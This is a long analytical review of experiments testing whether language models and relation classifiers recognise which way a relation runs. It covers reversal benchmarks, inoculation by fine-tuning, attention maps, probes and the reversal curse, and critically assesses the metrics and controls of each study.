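For Qwen2.5, the third explanation seems the most likely. Adding descriptions raised its tail-to-head score on FewRel from 2.7% to 69.6%, the highest of the five models. If it had been choosing the converse because it interpreted the labels as Wikidata does, descriptions that spell out this interpretation should not have changed its choices, but they could easily have changed the form of its replies. Mistral's head-to-tail score rose only from 2.3% to 14.4%, which is too small a jump to support the same inference.

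Counts of how often each model chose the gold relation, its converse or the unrelated option, or gave no recognisable answer, would distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report them. One of the two converse relations is always the gold answer in this benchmark, so the unrelated option cannot help identify cases where a model chooses one of them although neither is appropriate, as the paper says it does. It can only reveal cases where a model wrongly chooses the unrelated option, and only if someone reports how often that happens.

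### Descriptions and changed names

Averaged over models and directions, descriptions made little difference. With the original names, they raised the mean from 42.5 to 46.7 on FewRel and from 55.2 to 55.9 on TekGen, but neither change was statistically significant. The change closest to significance was on FewRel with masked names, where the mean rose from 37.7 to 42.6 (p = 0.07).

These averages again combine large changes in both directions. Descriptions nearly doubled Llama's head-to-tail score on FewRel, from 24.7% to 47.3%, but lowered its tail-to-head score on TekGen from 36.8% to 26.7%. If some gold labels contradict the descriptions, the average also mixes two opposite effects. Descriptions help a model that had not understood the options, but they lower a model's score when it follows them to an answer the benchmark counts as wrong.

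Changing the names had a smaller but more consistent effect. The models may have learned in training that Niels Bohr was Aage's father, and synthetic or masked names should keep them from using such facts.

| Dataset and prompt | Original names | Synthetic names | Masked names |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel, no descriptions | 42.5 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| FewRel, descriptions | 46.7 | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| TekGen, no descriptions | 55.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
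| TekGen, descriptions | 55.9 | 55.0 | 54.1 |

All four drops on FewRel are statistically significant, but none on TekGen are. Individual models sometimes did better without real names. For example, Flan-T5 XL's score on FewRel rose from 40.2% to 49.3% when masks replaced the names in head-to-tail questions that included descriptions.

Efeoglu and Paschke do not call the drops proof of memorisation. The anonymising tool misses some names, and they did not count how many. In the Bohr sentence, it replaced the father's name but left Aage's. New names can also sound odd in a sentence or change a parent's apparent gender.

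Familiar names could also help in one direction more than the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren’t?* (2025) found that when a fact links an entity that is common in the training data to a rare one, models recognise it better with the common entity as the subject. Niels Bohr is more famous than Aage, so a question that starts from Niels might be easier. But familiarity can explain only part of the gap on FewRel. The gap shrinks from 19 points with the original names to 16 with synthetic names, and 11 points remain with masks such as XXX, which the models can't recognise from their training.

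The masks introduce a bias because XXX always stands for the head and YYY for the tail. Every head-to-tail question asks for the relation from XXX to YYY, in alphabetical order, and every tail-to-head question reverses this order. If a model does better with alphabetical order, the result looks like an effect of direction. This may be why TekGen shows a significant difference only with masks, 59.9 from head to tail against 47.0 from tail to head (p = 0.003). Using XXX for the tail in half of the sentences would remove the bias.

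### Direction errors in scientific papers

In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) examine direction as one of several sources of error in a practical task, extracting relations between methods, tasks and datasets from papers on language processing. They annotated pairs of entities from 305 abstracts and 74 full papers. Their nine relations include superclass-of, part-of and directed-compare, which holds when the first method outperforms the second. A tenth label, irrelevant, covers about 90% of the pairs.

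They first sorted the mistakes of smaller models into three types by cause: failing to identify what a word refers back to, getting a relation's direction wrong, and misinterpreting the context. They then compared RE-SciBERT, which uses entity markers and a BERT model trained on scientific text, with larger language models further trained on their data. To test direction, they used pairs in reversed order from relations such as superclass-of and part-of. On the abstracts, T5 (3 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion) made direction errors less often than RE-SciBERT. On the full papers, the chat version of LLaMA 2 made the fewest direction errors.

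The list has superclass-of but no subclass-of, so the right answer for a reversed pair appears to be irrelevant. As with no_relation in TACRED, a model can then avoid direction errors by rarely naming a relation, and the chat version of LLaMA 2 seems to do this. On the full papers, it missed an average of 230 real relations per test run and named 118 that didn't exist, while T5 missed 114 and named 282 that didn't exist. Zhang and Zhang also suggest that LLaMA 2's cautious labeling may explain its lower error rates there.

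They also count cases where a model names a relation but picks the wrong one, which are rare, at between 3 and 27 per run for every model. But if the correct label for a reversed pair is "irrelevant", answering "superclass-of" counts as inventing a relation rather than picking the wrong one, so the low number is little evidence of whether the models know which way a relation runs.

Their example of a direction error that a larger model avoids has a similar weakness. In the example sentence, Struct-LP improves on the baseline "but not as well as G-Re-Rank". With G-Re-Rank as the first entity, RE-SciBERT answers irrelevant and T5 correctly answers directed-compare. But T5's explanation describes the two methods only as "directly compared" and doesn't identify the better one. T5 might give the same answer with Struct-LP first, where it would be wrong. The example therefore shows that T5 detected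 the comparison, but testing whether it identified the better method requires reversing the entities.

### Larger models and everyday errors

The five models in *Reversing Arrows* have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest current systems are far more capable, so the models' scores can't be assumed to apply to them. Zhang and Zhang tested the newer GPT-5 mini with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but without further training on their data. Its macro-F1 on the abstracts was only 23.8%, against 74.1% for T5. It found many of the real relations but also named a relation for many irrelevant pairs, and the scores do not show how many of these were reversed pairs.

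Few reversal tests have tried the strongest systems on ordinary sentences, so most of the other evidence from 2026 comes from people checking what language models produce in normal use. These checks do find errors of direction. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 errors by models that run on a user's own computer. In one typical error, a model answered that a region contains a place when the right relation was "part of". *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has a category for reversed relations in text that models write from triples. Given a triple in which Ferdinand d'Este is the voice of Rákosníček, a model wrote that Rákosníček was the voice of Ferdinand d'Este.

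Such errors are more common with some systems and materials than with others. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research tool in which a language model extracts triples from documents. A check of 6,014 triples found that 0.27%, or about 16, distorted the direction or meaning of the relation. One of them reversed cause and effect by listing media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people as worsening legal barriers for transgender people, when the misrepresentation resulted from the barriers. The tool corrected this after it found more evidence.

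That rate is far lower than the error rates in *Reversing Arrows*, but the two measure different things. The research tool's model chose which relations to extract and how to phrase them, so it could skip difficult ones, and nobody asked it about the same entities in the opposite order. A model can always write "the dam created the reservoir" correctly because that is the usual phrasing, and still give the wrong answer when a question starts from the reservoir.

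## What a pass or a failure shows about a black-box model

Lyu and colleagues proposed their test as a way to learn about black-box models, meaning neural networks whose workings researchers cannot yet interpret. They write that making such networks interpretable could take decades, while testing them in several ways is feasible now. But the same right or wrong answer can have several causes, and the tests differ in which causes they rule out.

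| Test | What the tester reverses | Right answer after the reversal | Main controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Direction Recognition, on SemEval | Entity marks | Same relation, other direction | Scores on the original sentences | PD, PIR, PPR |
| Swap rules on TACRED | Head and tail | Same label for symmetric relations, opposite label for the rest | Symmetric relations | Violation rate |
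| HANS | Subject and object in the hypothesis | Non-entailment | Passives that keep the meaning | Accuracy |
| Exchanged texts on SNLI | Premise and hypothesis | Same for contradictions, usually different for entailments | Contradictions | Accuracy for each original label |
| Directional subset of Levy/Holt | Premise and hypothesis | No entailment | Premise replaced with "true"; both orders at once | Normalised area under a curve |
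| ConvRe | Definition of the relation | The option that fits the new definition | Normal definitions, paraphrases, "relation R" | Accuracy |
| Questions on FewRel and TekGen | Question | Converse relation | Synthetic and masked names | Macro-F1 in each direction |

PPR is the only score here that requires right answers to both versions of an example. PIR and the violation rate also compare the two versions, but PIR counts any changed answer as a success, even a wrong one, and the violation rate misses pairs of wrong answers that satisfy the swap rules. PD and the other scores are computed from totals, which do not show how many pairs a model got fully right.

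### Rival explanations of a failure

Suppose a classifier labels "the disruption was caused by the strike" correctly when the disruption is marked as e1, but wrongly when the strike is. The classifier may be unable to detect the relation's direction, and its first label may have been right by chance. Other explanations are possible, and each needs a different control.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
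|---|---|---|
| The model cannot tell the direction | Reverse the relation by rewording the sentence, with the marks in their usual order | The model fails again |
| The input format is unfamiliar | The same rewording, then a little training on the new format | The model passes the reworded version, and the training removes the original failure |
| The model and the tester name the directions differently | Score the same answers by the other convention | Most errors become right answers |
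| Prior expectations override the text | Use neutral names for the relation or the entities | Scores rise on reversed examples and stay high on the originals |

Rescoring is the easiest control because it needs no new answers. EM-C may use "e1" in a label to mean the earlier noun. Under that convention, the answers it repeated on the reversed sentences are right. The base model repeated 79% of the answers it had got right on the originals. The same rescoring would change only 3% from wrong to right for C-GCN, which mostly switched to a third label. C-GCN therefore looks more like a network confused by an unfamiliar format, and EM-C like one that follows a different rule.

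Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction*, provide further evidence that the format was new to both. They tested whether relation classifiers keep track of which argument comes first in the text, but left SemEval out of that experiment because the label there already determines the order. If so, no SemEval classifier was trained on a sentence with the marks the other way round.

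Neutral names help control for prior expectations, but they are themselves unusual. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about who caused a change and who underwent it, addresses this by using common nouns, ordinary first names and labels such as "Name B". It also switches the two entities to catch shallow heuristics. A tester who uses only neutral names should at least check the unreversed examples too, because Claude 1.3's gain from "relation R" in ConvRe came with a loss under normal definitions.

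A model that answers questions can also fail because it doesn't understand the question. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that a model asked for the agent of a sentence must know what "agent" means and how the question relates to the sentence. One control is to ask an easy question in the same form. If Mistral can't pick the right option out of three when direction doesn't matter, its near-zero scores on FewRel are not evidence about whether it knows which way a relation runs.

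### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A more general control is to train the model on a few examples of the difficult kind. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compare this to exposing a patient to a small amount of a pathogen. They take a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a challenge set, and continue its training on a small part of the challenge set. They stop when its score on the original development data has not improved for five passes, then test it on both kinds of data. They distinguish three outcomes:

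- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could handle the challenge once it had seen examples.
- Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model.
- The score on the original test falls. The two datasets then conflict in some way, for example because they have different shares of each label.

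All three outcomes occurred in the paper's experiments. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to the hypotheses of inference examples. ESIM, one of the older inference networks, recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 such examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of the size of its original training data. Training on misspelled sentences barely helped. On problems with numbers, training on 100 examples closed the whole accuracy gap, but accuracy on the original test fell substantially.

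ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the number problems right. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. A recovery can therefore mean the model has found a shortcut in the challenge set. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the same worry for question answering.

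A researcher could continue training EM-C on 100 SemEval sentences with exchanged marks. That gives five or six sentences for each of the 18 directed labels, which is too few to teach a network how English expresses causes and containers but perhaps enough to teach it what the e1 mark means. If its score on reversed sentences rose close to 89 and its ordinary score did not fall, the format almost certainly caused the original failure. Lyu and colleagues trained on 8,000 reversed sentences, so their result is weaker evidence on this point.

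In the closest existing experiment, Min and colleagues added a few hundred swapped pairs to BERT's training data. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, this was the first outcome, because BERT mastered the swaps and kept its MNLI accuracy. But it got worse at passives that keep the meaning, and the ordinary test did not reveal this. Anyone who inoculates a model against reversals should also test it on nearby sentences whose right answer does not change.

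Training a model on altered examples sometimes lowers its scores on the ordinary test. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables improved its scores on such examples but lowered them on the original tests.

The method also needs a mixture of labels. If every example in the challenge set has the same label, the model can simply learn to give that label. This limits what we can conclude from the 20,000 swapped pairs that Nie and colleagues added to ESIM's training, because all of them were labeled as contradictions.

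Inoculation can hide mistakes in a benchmark. If the family labels in the FewRel questions are reversed, a model trained on a few of those questions would learn the reversed convention and score higher. We might then conclude that the model had lacked practice, when in fact the labels were wrong.

### Passing without a general grasp of direction

A high PPR on exchanged marks shows that a model uses the marks, but not that it has a general rule for direction. EM-ES had a PPR of 91% after paired training, but that training included reversed examples of all nine relations.

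Tests that reward a model for not giving an answer are easier to pass. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, tested how well language models recall facts from Wikidata. For an asymmetric relation, their metric is

score = 1 if the model completes (A, r, ?) with B and does not complete (B, r, ?) with A, and 0 otherwise

One of the asymmetric relations is date of birth. A model that outputs someone's correct birth date gets the point unless it also outputs that person as the date of birth of the date, which hardly any model would do. For such relations, the metric measures little more than factual recall. GPT-4 scored 21.8% on the asymmetric relations, but a model that did not represent direction at all could score as high if it recalled the same facts.

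Their metric for inverse relations is stricter. It divides the number of cases where the model gets both directions right by the number where it gets at least one right, so a model now loses points for failing the reverse question. GPT-4 scored 15.3% and BERT 18.1%. BERT's higher score doesn't mean it knew more, because the metric deliberately discounts how many facts a model can recall. The published example of an inverse pair is also doubtful, since it matches "instance of" with "has part".

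Tests of classifiers have the same weakness when the right answer to a reversed example is no_relation.

Gold labels reveal consistent errors like those Cho and colleagues counted, but not a shortcut that gives the right answer in both orders, such as choosing the more common verb as the more general one. To detect such a shortcut, the tester has to find examples where it gives the wrong answer.

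### Attention maps

Evidence from inside the network could in principle show how a model reached its answer. In BERT, each token's vector at one layer is computed partly from a weighted average of the vectors at the layer below. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own set of these weights, called attention weights.

Lyu and colleagues plotted the attention weights from the sentence token to the words of one test sentence, about a train crash "caused by terrorist attack". In EM-C, which failed their test, the sentence token attends mostly to "caused". After paired training, it also attends to an entity marker. In EMR-C, which receives the text of a candidate label, the sentence token attends to "caused" and to "cause effect" in the label, and only a little to the markers. They conclude that EM-C finds the word that states the relation but misses its direction.

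This fits with EM-C having taken the direction from the wording and ignored the marks, but it is weak evidence. It covers one sentence and one layer of each model. The maps for EM-C come from the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, where the vector for "caused" already contains information from the words around it, possibly including which noun is the cause. Attention to "caused" could therefore carry the direction too.

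Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about such maps. Some argue that attention helps explain what a network does, while others reply that it doesn't reliably show how important each part of the input is. An experiment would be more convincing. If a researcher swapped only the markers' vectors inside the network and the predicted direction flipped, the markers would have caused the flip.

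Denning and colleagues studied attention more systematically, using 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. The sentences had 12 grammatical structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's attention weights whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver or had them swapped. They tested each classifier on structures left out of its training. The classifier for the best head was 79% accurate, where chance is 50%. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most structures, active or passive.

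But the same kind of classifier mostly scored below 60% on the vectors that represent whole sentences, in BERT and three other models. In a separate experiment with simpler sentences, all four models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive sentence to be more similar. Denning and colleagues conclude that these models can extract who did what to whom, but that this information influences their representations less than it influences people's judgments.

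Even if that conclusion is right, a classifier can still do well on a reversal test. It needs only a small part of a vector to encode the direction, and further training can get it to use that part. The four models were trained only to predict words, and even the largest, with 8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's internal vectors. Alt and colleagues built 14 probes and applied them to more than 40 relation classifiers. One probe predicted whether the head comes before the tail in the text, as it does in "Bayer acquired Monsanto" but not in "The acquisition of Monsanto by Bayer".

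How easily a probe can read off the order of the arguments is a bad guide to how well a model classifies relations. On TACRED, the probe scored 97.3% on a model that simply adds up the vectors of all the words, but that model had an F1 of only 39.4 on relation classification. The best relation classifier had an F1 of 66.9, but the probe scored only 78.6% on it. Always guessing the more common order is right 54.7% of the time. One reason for the mismatch is that the order alone does not determine the direction. Bayer is the buyer in both sentences about Bayer, and a model has to combine the order with the wording to identify the buyer.

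Probes also identified entity types from a basic convolutional network's vectors. They were right 94.0% of the time for the head and 85.8% for the tail, compared with 66.4% and 33.5% for guessing the most common type. The models therefore had ready access to the information needed to reject an impossible reversal from the entity types alone.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating this correlation as evidence that the information controls the model's behaviour. A probe may also learn something narrower than intended. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three recent language models to tell who acted on whom, using noun pairs such as doctor and nurse. Accuracy was about 98% on noun pairs from the training data. On a new pair, it was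 between 59% and 64% when the probe used the vector of the noun itself, and well below chance when it used the vector at the end of the sentence, a result they attribute to their set-up.

One of these models, Gemma 3 27B, was right 99% of the time when asked directly who had acted. The probe's failure on new pairs is therefore better evidence about the probe than about the model. The probe was trained on only two noun pairs and may have learned facts about those nouns.

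Changing the internal vectors and watching the output gives stronger evidence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a language model's vectors can be rebuilt from pairs of words and roles, such as "photographer" as subject and "teacher" as object. Each word and each role has its own vector, and the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

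combines them. Here fᵢ is the vector of a word, rᵢ is the vector of its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and W and b fit the result to the model's own vectors. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

When vectors built this way replaced those from seven language models, a separately trained network reconstructed simple sentences from them perfectly. In GPT-OSS, the researchers put the replacements back into the model itself. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The method also worked for words in roles they had never filled during fitting, unlike the probes of Dawlah and colleagues, which were trained on far fewer nouns.

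This is good evidence that at least some models represent and use the roles of subject and object. It is less clear that they represent who did what to whom independently of grammar, because the subject of a passive sentence is not the one who acts. For more complex sentences, roles based on a word's position in the sentence fitted the seven models' vectors better than roles based on syntax.

### Reading a sentence and recalling a fact

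All these reading tests give the model a sentence that states or implies the answer. Recalling a fact from training is a different task. A language model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" may be unable to name the director when asked about the film. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The same model can often reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so a model that fails at recall may still read the relation correctly.

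*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a reading test based on the reversal curse. The prompt states "The son of Michael is John" and continues with "The father of John is". The test compares the probabilities of Michael and John as the next word. In the control, the prompt instead repeats "The son of Michael is", which a model can complete by copying.

A failure to recall a reversed fact also has more than one possible explanation. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained it on statements such as "A's parent is B", then on questions of the form "A's parent is whom?". The table shows how often it answered four other questions correctly.

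| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

"Whose child is A?" runs in the same direction as the training, yet the model did worse on it than on "Who is B's child?", which runs in the opposite direction. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains at least as much of the failure as direction does, although He and colleagues present the failure as a reversal curse in a model that should have been immune to it. Their remedy, which includes training on some reversed facts, raised the two reversed scores only to 49.8% and 26.3%.

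### One stored fact or two

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026) examines what changes inside a model that overcomes the reversal curse. It compares ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. One uses BERT. The other uses Gemma 3 4B, which writes from left to right but first receives a copy of the sentence with some words hidden.

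After ordinary training, the models reversed almost none of the held-out facts. When the researchers hid the first entity during training and had the models predict it from the rest of the sentence, BERT reversed 86.4% of facts about fictional celebrities and Gemma reversed 45.0%. When they never hid that entity, accuracy fell to 0%, so success depended on practice at predicting it.

The researchers then compared the internal vectors that the models use to answer the forward and the reversed question. If a model stored each fact once for both directions, they expected these two vectors to be closer to each other than to the vectors for unrelated facts, but the two were far apart. The researchers also subtracted one vector from the other and trained a probe to distinguish this difference from the difference between the vectors for two separate facts. The probe could not tell a fact and its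 reverse from two unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT it mostly confused them with two facts about the same entity. The researchers concluded that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry.

The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The forward question ends in B and the reversed one in A, so the two vectors have to lead to different answers. They could be far apart even if both depended on a single fact stored elsewhere in the network. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and the study notes that its probe cannot detect a nonlinear link between the two directions. The study is also inconsistent about which model's vectors are more strongly grouped by entity, naming Gemma in one place and BERT in another.

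A more direct test would be to edit a stored fact in one direction, for example by training the model to say that someone else directed Daphne Barrington's film, and then ask the question in the other direction. If that answer changed too, the two directions would share some stored information, but if it stayed the same, the case for two separate entries would be much stronger.

### Whether a pass is understanding

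Denning and colleagues argue that critics often set the bar for understanding language too high by requiring common sense, logical reasoning or experience of the world. In people, these abilities are separate from processing language, just as someone who can't paint a copy of a picture may still see it well. Working out who did what to whom is closer to language itself. If we define understanding narrowly, leaving out those other abilities, a model that gets this right across many wordings and unfamiliar names understands that part of a sentence.

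People also take shortcuts. They can use plausibility to work out that the boy kicked the ball, and the online participants tested on HANS were right only 76% of the time. It would be odd to say a model lacks understanding because it sometimes relies on plausibility too, provided it can also get the answer right when plausibility doesn't help.

Denning and colleagues, however, point out that a right answer to a prompt may come from a memorised template or a shallow heuristic, and that performance often varies with the wording, so they prefer to look inside the model. But internal evidence is not necessarily better, as the probe that failed on new noun pairs shows. Finding two stored entries for each fact would not settle whether a model knows which way a relation runs either, since people may also learn the two directions of a fact separately.

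The disagreement is partly about whether "understanding" refers to what a model can do or to how it does it. In the first sense, the word implies success beyond the test examples, including on new relations, reworded sentences and neutral names. A PPR of 91% on nine relations that the model was trained on in both directions justifies only the narrower claim that it labels both directions of these relations correctly.
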